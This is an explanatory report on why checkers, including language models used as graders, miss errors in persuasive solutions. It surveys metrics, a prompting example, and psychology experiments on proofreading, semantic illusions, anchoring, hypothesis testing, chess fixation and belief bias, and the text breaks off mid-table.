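# Why checkers miss errors in persuasive solutions, and which checking methods help

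## What it means to check someone else's solution

Checking a solution means deciding whether it is correct after someone else has worked it out. Teachers do this when they mark homework, and referees do it when they read a submitted proof. Language models now grade other models' answers, and developers use the grades to pick which answer a user sees or to train the next model. This report calls the checker the verifier and the writer of the solution the solver. The verifier normally starts by reading the solution and so follows the solver's route through the problem, which may affect which steps the verifier rechecks.

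A verifier can go wrong in two ways. It can judge a wrong solution correct, which is a false acceptance, or judge a correct solution wrong, which is a false rejection. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, a study of language models as checkers, put the matter in symbols. A response r to a problem x contains some written reasoning and a final answer a(r), and it counts as correct if a(r) equals the true answer y*(x). The verifier V returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. The catch rate is then

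Pr[ V(x, r) = 0 | a(r) ≠ y*(x) ],

the probability that the verifier rejects a response whose answer is wrong. Research papers usually label it the true negative rate. Its counterpart, the true positive rate, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response. By this definition a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step still counts as correct. That is tolerable for problems with a single numerical answer but not for proofs.

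### Why overall accuracy hides missed errors

How often a verifier's verdict is right is a poor measure of how many errors it misses when most solutions are correct. The invented figures below describe three verifiers who each judge the same 1,000 solutions, 900 correct and 100 wrong.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 900) | Wrong solutions rejected (of 100) | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
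|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Lenient | 882 | 30 | 91.2% | 30% | 92.6% |
| Strict | 810 | 90 | 90.0% | 90% | 98.8% |

The lenient verifier has the best accuracy but catches only 30 of the 100 wrong solutions. The strict verifier catches three times as many, yet its accuracy is no better than that of a verifier who never reads anything. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that a rater who blindly accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time.

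Zhou and colleagues correct for this by averaging the catch rate and the true positive rate, which gives the three verifiers 50%, 64% and 90%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the solver's own accuracy from the last column of the table to show how much someone would gain by keeping only the accepted solutions. By that measure the gains are 0, 2.6 and 8.8 percentage points. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare the verifier's accuracy with that of always giving the more common verdict, and subtract the second from the first. When 10% of candidates are wrong, a verifier must therefore beat 90% accuracy to be of any use. Their rule would make the strict verifier worthless, because it counts a false rejection as heavily as a false acceptance. Whether that is fair depends on what follows a rejection, which might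 be a second attempt by a machine or a week of an expert's work. The catch rate can also mislead if nobody reports the false rejections beside it, because a verifier who rejects everything catches every error.

### Why people expect checking to be easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Similarly, filling in a Sudoku grid can take an hour, while checking it means looking for repeated digits. Computer scientists generalize this contrast in the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP, which holds that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method of finding them. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), several standard AI methods assume the everyday version of this conjecture, that checking a solution is easier than finding one.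 These methods include "best-of-n", in which a model writes many solutions and a verifier picks one.

For many tasks, checking a solution is no easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Lu and colleagues observe that for questions of fact, the verifier needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. Checking can even be harder than solving when many answers are right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a big dartboard, which is easy to hit but whose exact edge may be difficult to draw. The solver needs only one safe answer,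 while the verifier must judge any answer submitted, including borderline ones.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. Davidson and colleagues trained eight small models on invented facts and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. But after further training on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer while still confirming both the old and the new. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, which covers multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, reports that models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, and better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. These findings are compatible because recognizing a true statement and rejecting a plausible false one are different skills, and the catch rate measures only the second.

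The easy checks also work without the solver's reasoning. A verifier can see that a Sudoku row contains two sevens without knowing how the solver filled it in. Where no such test exists, the verifier must either redo the work or follow the solver's steps. Following the steps is usually quicker, but it lets the solver decide what the verifier looks at.

### The solar-installation example

OpenAI's *Prompt Engineering*, a 2023 guide to writing instructions for language models, gives an example of a verifier that followed along with a solution and missed the error. Someone is planning a solar power installation. Land costs $100 per square foot, solar panels cost $250 per square foot, and maintenance costs a flat $100,000 per year plus $10 per square foot. The task is to express the total first-year cost as a function of the number of square feet, x.

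The student's solution runs as follows:

- land: 100x
- solar panels: 250x
- maintenance: 100,000 + 100x
- total: 100x + 250x + 100,000 + 100x = 450x + 100,000

The maintenance line should read 100,000 + 10x, so the total is 100x + 250x + 100,000 + 10x = 360x + 100,000. The error adds $90 per square foot. For 1,000 square feet, the student's formula gives $550,000 instead of the correct $460,000.

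When asked only to determine whether the student's solution was correct, the model replied that it was. The guide then changes the instruction so that the model must solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the student's before giving a verdict. This time the model arrived at 360x + 100,000, rejected the student's total and identified the maintenance line as the source of the error.

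Every step after the maintenance line is right, and 100 + 250 + 100 does make 450. A verifier who only checks that each line follows from the ones before it will find nothing wrong, because the error is a mismatch between the maintenance line and the problem statement. To find it, the verifier has to return to the problem and work out what the maintenance line should contain, as anyone solving the problem must.

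The example is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose it to illustrate a piece of advice and the models of 2023 were far less capable than those of 2026. The model also gave a one-sentence verdict under the first instruction but wrote out a calculation under the second, so the extra working may have helped by itself. Both prompts included the student's solution, but the guide goes on to suggest a stricter version in which the model first receives only the problem, so that the student's attempt cannot bias its solution.

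A checker who solves the problem first must also compare the two solutions. In an undated forum thread, *Wrong answer on example "instructing the model to work out its own solution first"*, a learner describes running a version of the same exercise. The model calculated the correct answer, 360x + 100,000, but answered "Yes" when asked whether the student's incorrect solution agreed with it, and graded the student correct. Measuring how much solving first helps across many problems requires controlled trials.

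### Three explanations for a missed error

Some errors are hard to see no matter how the solution is laid out. A dropped minus sign on the ninth page of a calculation may escape a competent, attentive verifier who has no particular faith in the solver. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models fail to detect small local errors in solutions that are otherwise nearly right. This seems to be because such errors are hard to spot, though the correct steps around an error may also make it look right.

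A second possibility is that the verifier shares the solver's blind spot and would have made the same error alone. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe an example from a power engineering course at Georgia Tech. They gave 30 students an incorrect solution written by ChatGPT o1 and asked them to find, explain and correct its errors. The problem was to choose a coil and a switched capacitor to offset a load's reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between source and load without doing useful work. The load's demand varied between −36 and 60 units. ChatGPT chose components that fully cancelled the demand at the two ends of that range, which leaves up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. The best design fully cancels it at −12 and 36, which leaves at most 24 units uncancelled anywhere in the range.

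About a quarter of the class found none of the three errors in the solution, although the assignment told them to look for errors. One student mentioned solving the problem before looking at ChatGPT's output, reaching the same wrong answer, and then not knowing how to proceed. That answer comes from matching the two extremes, which is a natural first idea, and this student tried it without having seen the solution. We can't tell whether the others who found nothing would have done the same, because nobody recorded what they would have answered alone.

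Lu and colleagues found that, across pairs of AI solvers and verifiers, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Shared blind spots would produce this correlation, but so would a preference for familiar-looking reasoning, and we can't distinguish between them from the correlation alone.

The remaining explanation is inherited framing, in which the verifier follows the solution's reasoning and misses an error it would otherwise have caught. It adopts the solution's assumptions about what the problem is, which steps matter and what needs no checking. In the solar example, the student's list already divides the cost into land, panels and maintenance, so a verifier who accepts the list as a faithful copy of the problem has only the addition left to check. A shared blind spot is unlikely in this case because the model could clearly do the sum. Inherited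 framing could explain the missed error, but so could the verifier doing too little working of its own.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Hard errors require more time, more skill or better tools. A shared blind spot requires a different verifier, with different habits and training. Hiding the solver's reasoning from the verifier helps only with inherited framing, and it may also hide the part where the error is visible.

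### Judging the same answer with and without the reasoning

All three explanations lead to the same result, a wrong solution marked "correct". To tell them apart, an experimenter can have the same verifier judge the same wrong answer twice, once seeing only the problem and the answer (answer-only checking) and once seeing the reasoning as well. Zhu and colleagues, who build their study on these two settings, note that the verdict with reasoning means little without the answer-only verdict as a baseline, because a verifier may reject a wrong answer either because the reasoning revealed the error or because the answer was easy to reject anyway.

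Suppose, with invented counts again, that a verifier judges 100 wrong answers in both settings.

| | Caught with the reasoning | Missed with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught from the answer alone | 35 | 25 |
| Missed from the answer alone | 23 | 17 |

The verifier catches 60 errors when it sees only the answer and 58 when it also sees the reasoning. Although the totals are close, seeing the reasoning changes the verdict on 48 of the 100 answers. In 25 cases, the verifier misses an error it had caught from the answer alone, which is the mark of inherited framing. In the other 23, the reasoning reveals an error it had missed. These effects nearly cancel, but a solver who learned to write more reassuringly could make the verifier miss many more errors without making any new kind of mistake.

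The 17 errors that the verifier missed both ways are either hard to spot or ones it would make itself. We can roughly separate the two kinds by having the verifier solve each problem from scratch and seeing whether it gets the same wrong answer.

Some verdicts change by chance, because people's attention wanders and a language model can give different verdicts on identical text. If the verifier judged the 100 answers twice, seeing only the answer each time, and ten verdicts changed from "caught" to "missed", then chance could account for about ten of the 25 losses, without any effect from the reasoning. A careful experiment repeats each setting to measure this variation.

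Human checkers also remember answers they have already judged, so they cannot judge them afresh. Zhu and colleagues therefore showed each student participant any given item in only one setting. This avoids the memory problem, but the experimenter can no longer see whether a person's verdict changes between settings. The experimenter still gets the totals for each setting (the 60 and the 58), but can estimate the changes in each direction (the 25 and the 23) only if enough people judge each answer to compare the settings item by item.

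A fair comparison also requires verifiers to put in similar effort whether or not they see the reasoning. Verifiers who see only an answer are more likely to solve the problem themselves instead of just reading a solution, so a difference in judgments may come from effort more than from persuasion. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the AI raters think when they saw only the answer, but not when they also saw the reasoning, because that combination came closest to how their human participants judged. The choice is defensible, but the gap between the two settings then reflects the difference in thinking as well as the presence of the reasoning.

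Finally, the experimenter has to run the same comparison on correct answers. If reading the reasoning makes a verifier more suspicious of every answer, the verifier will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Zhu and colleagues combine both effects into a single score for whether reasoning helps its readers. This experiment doesn't carry over neatly to proofs, because without the reasoning the verifier can judge only the statement of the theorem, which may be true even if the proof is wrong.

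## Laboratory experiments on reading for errors

Psychologists have studied missed errors mainly with two tasks. In proofreading experiments, people mark the mistakes in a passage. In experiments on "semantic illusions", people answer or judge simple general-knowledge questions, some of which contain a wrong name. Both tasks are much simpler than checking a solution, but experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is and can often confirm that the reader knew enough to catch it.

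### How expectation fills in text

Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, cites an estimate that proficient readers of English skip up to a third of the words in a passage. Their eyes rest on one spot for a little under a quarter of a second, jump about eight letters and rest again. Readers fill the gaps from what they know of the language, the subject and the text so far, which psychologists call top-down processing. They also use bottom-up processing, which starts from the letters on the page, but they rely more on expectation when they know what is coming. In an experiment that Burgoyne describes, Hyönä and Niemi had people read the same essay twice. On the second reading, people paused slightly less often, 9.3 times per sentence instead of 9.8, and for slightly less time.

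When readers expect a particular word, they miss some errors more easily than others. Suppose a student means to write "campus life is expensive" but types "lofe" for "life". Anyone who looks at the word will notice, because "lofe" isn't a word in any context. If the student types "like" instead, the reader sees a real word that looks similar, and the intended meaning is already obvious. To catch the error, the reader has to read the word itself and not just infer it from context.

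### Proofreading familiar text

Early experiments found that people were better at proofreading a text they already knew. If expectation hides errors, they should have been worse. In Levy (1983), *Proofreading familiar text*, some participants read correct copies of short passages several times, then looked for misspellings such as "ahout" in faulty copies. By Burgoyne's account, they caught about 10% more of the errors than people who were new to the passages, and they worked faster. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the design and again found that people proofread familiar passages faster and more accurately.

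People who knew a passage might have stopped reading it and only scanned for non-words. Levy and three colleagues tested this in 1986 with errors that were real words, such as "sail" for "sale", which readers can catch only by following the meaning. Familiarity still helped readers catch these errors.

These participants already knew the passages from correct copies, so they could notice where the faulty copy differed from what they expected. They were more like a verifier with an answer key than one who has read only a flawed solution. Their results therefore don't show that rereading a flawed solution would help anyone find the flaw.

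Daneman and Stainton (1993) compared familiar text with text people had written themselves. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, and the experimenters added 24 errors to each essay. Some students then proofread their own essay. Others proofread a classmate's, either without having seen it before or after reading a correct copy three times. All the students knew that errors had been added.

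As Burgoyne reports the results, students who had read a correct copy of a classmate's essay caught 7 percentage points more errors than students new to the essay, which agrees with Levy. But students proofreading their own essays caught 20 points fewer than those who had read a correct copy, and so about 13 fewer than those new to the essay. Daneman and Stainton argued that the writers were so familiar with their essays that they used an occasional word on the page as a cue and filled in the rest from memory. In a second experiment, the writers proofread after a two-week delay and did as well on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else.

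The first experiment had only 10 people per condition and the second had 20, so a few careless proofreaders could have changed the averages a lot. Later results were the opposite. *Error detection/correction in collaborative writing* (Pilotti and Chodorow, 2009) had people correct one passage they had written and one by another person, after a computer program had replaced short grammatical words with other real words. People did better on their own passage.

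Burgoyne closely repeated Daneman and Stainton's study with more people and an eye tracker. Sixty-three students wrote essays of about 500 words, and a program added 20 errors to each. Students caught 88.6% of the errors in their own essays and 83.3% in other people's. Daneman and Stainton had found the reverse, but the difference in Burgoyne's study could be due to chance (p = .059). Students checking their own essays read less closely (their eyes paused 661 times on average, against 777 for students checking someone else's), yet they caught at least as many errors. Across the whole group, however, students whose eyes paused more often tended to catch more errors.

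Perhaps 20 minutes of hurried writing had not made the students familiar enough with their essays. Burgoyne therefore ran a second experiment, in which half of 100 students spent five minutes trying to memorize a correct copy of the essay they were about to proofread.

| Share of errors caught | Did not study the essay | Studied the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Own essay | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Someone else's essay | 85.6% | 88.8% |

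The pattern matches the overfamiliarity theory, since studying lowered the score for one's own essay and raised it for someone else's. But with 25 students in each condition, none of the differences was statistically significant. Burgoyne pooled both experiments and found that people did worse on their own writing by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval ran from more than half a standard deviation worse to a third of a standard deviation better. Detecting an effect as small as the pooled estimate would take about 4,300 participants.

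The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that people are bad at proofreading their own writing, though a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. We can also learn little from it about how people judge their own arguments, because people believe their conclusions, and typing errors involve no such belief.

### Which errors proofreaders miss most often

The kind of error had a more consistent effect than who wrote the text. Burgoyne's program changed some words into other real words and some into misspellings. It changed both content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "or" and "of". The table gives the share of each kind that students caught, counting each error once in each pair of columns.

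| | Wrong words | Misspellings | In content words | In function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (63 students) | 84.9% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| One week later (48 of them) | 81.3% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 83.2% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 82.0% |

In all three comparisons, students missed wrong words more often than misspellings, although the first difference could have been due to chance. The wrong words and misspellings were the same length on average, so length can't explain the difference. A wrong word is harder to catch because it looks acceptable until the reader considers what the sentence means.

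The gap between content and function words was reliable in all three rows, but word length may explain it. The altered function words averaged 3.8 letters and the altered content words 4.7, and readers skip short words more often. Burgoyne cites an early study in which readers looked directly at 83% of content words but only 38% of function words. When later researchers matched the two kinds for length and frequency, readers skipped about 17% of each. Readers may therefore miss errors in short words because they don't look at those words, regardless of who wrote the text or how persuasive it is.

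Burgoyne's eye-tracking analysis did not separate errors that students never looked at from errors they looked at without noticing. This distinction would matter to a verifier because closer reading remedies only the first kind.

### The Moses illusion

The best-known semantic illusion is a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", though most of them know that it was Noah in the Bible story. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on the effect in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that participants in these experiments gave the ordinary answer to 52.3% of the questions with a wrong name, despite having the relevant knowledge and being warned that some questions might be unanswerable. That figure is based on only four questions, but later experiments with many more questions have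 found the same effect.

People miss the wrong name even when they have read it. Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues (2024) note in *The how and the when of semantic illusions* that Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, so the participants must have taken in the word "Moses" at least as a sound. The illusion depends on how well the wrong name fits. Few people accept a question about how many animals Nixon took on the Ark, but they accept Adam or Abraham, also Old Testament figures, much more often. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments, including one in which Dutch readers accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was not.

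The usual explanation, partial matching, is that readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it matches. An ark, animals and a biblical patriarch match the story of Noah well enough that the reader retrieves the story and answers from it. This is normally sensible, because people often misspeak and listeners usually want to know what the speaker meant.

The shared blind spot is the easiest of the three explanations for a missed error to rule out here. Many experimenters ask participants afterwards who took the animals on the Ark, which amounts to having each person solve the problem alone. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, report that in one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, leaving out every question whose underlying fact the participant didn't know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%. Büttner's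 table includes experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991) in which people still fell for 31% of the distorted questions just after studying or memorizing the true facts, compared with 35% when they hadn't studied them.

Reder and Kusbit tested another explanation, that participants notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They told some people to ignore small distortions and others to report them. People were slower and made more errors when they had to report the distortions. If everyone had noticed them, reporting them should have been at least as easy as ignoring them.

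Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice version that always included "can't say" as an option. The students chose it for 39% of the distorted questions (the catch rate) and 11% of the sound ones (false rejections). They gave the ordinary answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In later experiments, paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones reduced the illusion only slightly.

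Instructions and workload matter more than money. In a Dutch experiment listed in Büttner's table, people fell for 33% of the distorted questions when they had to be both fast and accurate. When only accuracy counted, they fell for 18% but also raised more false alarms. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people who only had to look for distortions responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer the questions. Following a solution may similarly interfere with checking it, although a trivia question is a poor model of a long calculation.

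Readers who fall for the illusion may still sense that something is wrong. Beucler and colleagues had 100 people answer 20 trivia questions twice, first in a hurry while doing a second mental task and then with as much time as they wanted. Half of the questions contained a wrong name. Even in the hurried round, some participants correctly rejected these questions, and those who gave the ordinary answer were less confident than they were on sound questions. Asking a verifier for a confidence rating as well as a verdict may therefore be worthwhile, though the experiment doesn't show how many more errors this would catch.

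### Moving the wrong name into focus

In the Moses question, the words "how many" direct attention to the number. Erickson and Mattson suspected that this focus caused the illusion, so in a second experiment they asked participants whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. Because the illusion didn't disappear, they concluded that focus was not its root cause. But the second experiment also changed the task, because participants were now judging a claim instead of answering a question.

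Brédart and Modolo (1988) asked participants to judge written French statements as true or false, and varied only which part of the statement was emphasized. Some statements emphasized the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark." Others emphasized something else, as in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark." According to Büttner's table, participants accepted 9.2% of the false statements when the wrong name was emphasized and 34.1% when it wasn't.

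This is the most direct laboratory evidence that a writer's choice of emphasis affects which part of a sentence readers compare with what they know. The two versions make the same false claim, a reader needs the same fact to reject either one, and the experimenters checked that participants knew that fact. Neither ignorance nor the difficulty of the fact can therefore explain why participants wrongly accepted one version almost four times as often as the other.

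Moving a phrase to the front of a sentence changes the grammar as well as the emphasis, and some of the resulting constructions are harder to follow than others. To avoid this, Brédart and Docquier (1989) left the word order alone and put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. Participants accepted 13.5% of the false statements when the wrong name was emphasized and 31.7% when another word was, which is close to the earlier result.

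Capitals may also just make readers more suspicious, so that they reject more true statements along with the false ones. Kamas and colleagues found this effect. In one of their experiments, people studied the true facts beforehand with the key name in capitals, and the apparent improvement came from a greater willingness to call any question wrong. When the capitals were in the question itself and the instructions didn't mention them, people did get better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, but they also became more willing to reject questions in general. Capitals therefore work partly by improving detection and partly by making readers more suspicious.

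Grammar can have a similar effect without any obvious emphasis. Baker and Wagner (1987) placed false information either in the main clause of a sentence or in a subordinate clause, where writers usually put background that they expect readers to accept. One false detail was that doctors used rats, instead of leeches, for bloodletting. In short paragraphs, readers caught 80% of the false details in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two clauses of equal standing, readers caught 78% of the errors in the first and 79% in the second, so position in the sentence did not explain the difference.

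Mathematical writing uses the same constructions all the time. A writer who begins a sentence with "since the sequence is bounded" presents the boundedness as settled and directs the reader to what follows from it. If Baker and Wagner's result carries over, verifiers will examine such a claim less often than one stated in its own sentence. However, nobody in these experiments was reading mathematics, and the gap of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the one Brédart and Modolo found.

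Most of these errors consist of a single wrong word, which a reader can catch by recalling a single fact. Barton and Sanford (1993) tested an error closer to a flawed line of thought. They asked people where to bury the survivors after an air crash. In their first experiment, 60% noticed that survivors should not be buried. Only 17.5% noticed when the question described the people as injured, wounded or maimed, words that imply they are alive without stating it. When the question asked about the "surviving dead", a contradiction in two words, 23% noticed.

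The setting also affected how many people caught the problem. In another of their experiments, between 26% and 46% caught it when the question concerned a plane crash, depending on the phrasing, and between 73% and 93% when it concerned a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings deaths to mind, so a question about burial seems natural. The mistake still lies in the meanings of a few words, and a reader can see it without following any steps. In a flawed solution, however, two consecutive lines can each be sensible even though the second doesn't follow from the first.

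## Laboratory experiments on judging a line of reasoning

A verifier judges a solution in several steps, so an idea they pick up early can affect where they look next and which tests they run. Psychologists have studied such effects with number estimates, guessing games, chess positions and short logical arguments. Most of these experiments don't involve checking another person's solution, so they can show how an early idea misleads people but not how often it misleads verifiers.

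### Anchoring on a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than this number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce it.

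Nobody offered an argument for either number, so anchoring doesn't depend on persuasive reasoning, and hiding a solver's reasoning won't prevent it. A verifier who sees only the final answer before making a rough estimate to check it may still estimate too close to that answer, so it is safer to make the estimate first.

A partial calculation can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers, which give a much larger product in the descending version, and guessed the rest. The order of the numbers in a solution could also affect whether a total looks reasonable to a hurried verifier. Anchoring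 is mainly a danger when the verifier estimates instead of calculating, because the full calculation gives the same answer in either order.

Anchoring is a very reliable effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 separate samples, totaling 6,344 people. Ten effects, including anchoring, replicated consistently. The anchoring questions came from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). People who read that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high estimated its height at 11,800 feet on average, while those who read that it is less than 45,500 feet estimated 34,500. Both statements are true, since the mountain is about 29,000 feet high.

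Psychologists are less sure why anchoring happens. Strack and Mussweiler proposed that people test whether the anchor could be the right value, which brings to mind knowledge that fits it (Strack and Mussweiler, *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*; later Mussweiler and Strack, 1999, *Hypothesis-consistent testing and semantic priming in the anchoring paradigm*). Someone who considers whether Everest might be 45,500 feet high thinks of thin air and oxygen tanks, and those thoughts still come to mind easily when that person estimates the height. If this "selective accessibility" account is right, just asking whether a solver's answer is correct would make supporting evidence easier to recall.

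Later tests count against this account. In 2019, Harris and colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate a key result from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, one of the studies behind the account, and that none of their five experiments supported the mechanism. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes another test, in which people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. The examples did not shift toward the anchor. Anchoring is therefore good evidence that seeing an answer affects a verifier's own estimate, but poor evidence that testing an answer brings to mind reasons to accept it.

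### Tests that cannot expose an error

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fit. A typical student guesses "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit, so the student becomes confident and announces the guess, but Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

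Many psychologists took this as evidence of a general "confirmation bias", a preference for evidence that supports what people already think. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of the behavior comes from a simpler habit, the "positive test strategy" of testing cases in which people expect their hypothesis to hold. This strategy may be sensible or useless, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

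Let H be the set of cases that fit the guess and T the set of cases that fit the true rule. Testing a case inside H exposes an error if the case is not in T, which has probability P(not T | H). Testing a case outside H exposes an error if the case is in T, which has probability P(T | not H).

In Wason's task, H lies entirely inside T, because every set of even numbers going up by two is also increasing. P(not T | H) is therefore zero, and no number of positive tests can expose the mistake. A participant has to try something like 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not the guess. If the guess is instead too broad, so that T lies entirely inside H, only positive tests can expose the mistake.

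Often the guess and the truth partly overlap. Suppose that each covers the same share p of all cases. The guess then wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, but those it leaves out are scattered among a different number of other cases. This gives

P(T | not H) = [p / (1 − p)] × P(not T | H).

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the guess covers 100 and the truth covers 100, with 80 in both. A positive test, which checks a case inside the guess, exposes an error 20 times in 100. A test outside the guess does so 20 times in 900, so the positive test is nine times as likely to find a mistake. Klayman and Ha's defense of the strategy rests on situations like this one, where the property is rare and the guess is about as broad as the truth.

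In algebra, substituting answers back into the original equation can expose a false solution but cannot reveal a missing one. If a solver says that the solution of x² = 9 is x = 3, a verifier can substitute 3 and get 9 = 9 without learning that −3 is also a solution. If a solver squares both sides of √(x + 2) = x and reports the solutions 2 and −1, substituting −1 gives 1 = −1, which shows that −1 is not a solution. A verifier who accepts a solver's list of cases can likewise check each one carefully and still miss a case the solver left out.

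*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that people can discover a guess is wrong without trying to disprove it. Someone who also considers "any increasing numbers" might test 1, 2, 3 as an example of that second hypothesis and learn that the first was too narrow. An alternative answer can therefore help a verifier choose better tests, even if the verifier isn't sure the alternative is right. However, Wason's students formed their own guesses, and people may test somebody else's guess more severely.

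### Fixation on a first idea

An experiment with chess players shows more clearly what happens when someone looks for an alternative. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows. The other took three moves but was less familiar. In a magazine article, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that five players found the smothered mate, said they were looking for something faster, and after an average of 37 seconds insisted that nothing faster existed.

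An eye tracker showed that while the players believed they were searching for alternatives, their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate and seldom went to those needed for the three-move win. A second group of similar strength saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and all of them found the three-move win. Some players who had missed this win in the first position refused to believe it had been there.

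Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) review their experiments in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* and also compare players of different strengths. *Einstellung* is the German word psychologists use for a fixed approach to a problem. The table shows how many players found the three-move win with and without the familiar solution on the board. Skill is in standard deviations above the average rated player.

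| Skill level | Familiar solution available | Familiar solution removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Master (+5) | 50% | 100% |
| Master (+4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master (+3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (+2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (+1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution was available, players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who didn't have it as a distraction. The distraction carried over to the second position, even though the board was nearly identical. Experts who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, compared with 37 seconds for experts who hadn't.

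This resembles inherited framing more closely than anything in the proofreading experiments does. The players were capable of finding the three-move win, but they missed it because another idea came to mind first. Unlike in inherited framing, though, that idea came from their own memory rather than from a solution they were reading. More importantly, the idea was correct, since the smothered mate they kept returning to does win the game.

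Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 expert and 17 novice players, who had up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at its corner of the board throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and shifted their gaze to other parts of the board.

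Fixation may therefore make people more likely to miss a better alternative than to miss a flaw in their first idea. That is reassuring for a verifier, who only needs to find the flaw. But the comparison depends on a single position in which the familiar move was good. Chess players also habitually test a move by looking for the opponent's best reply, whereas someone reading a long calculation has no opponent whose reply would expose a bad step.

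### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. They gave students short passages containing two premises, the statements from which an argument starts, and asked whether a certain conclusion had to be true if the passage was. One of the arguments ran roughly as follows:

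- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could hold and the conclusion would be false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, but most people find that hard to believe. By swapping the terms, the researchers could give valid and invalid arguments either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. This table shows the share of students who judged that the conclusion followed.

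| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second experiment (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
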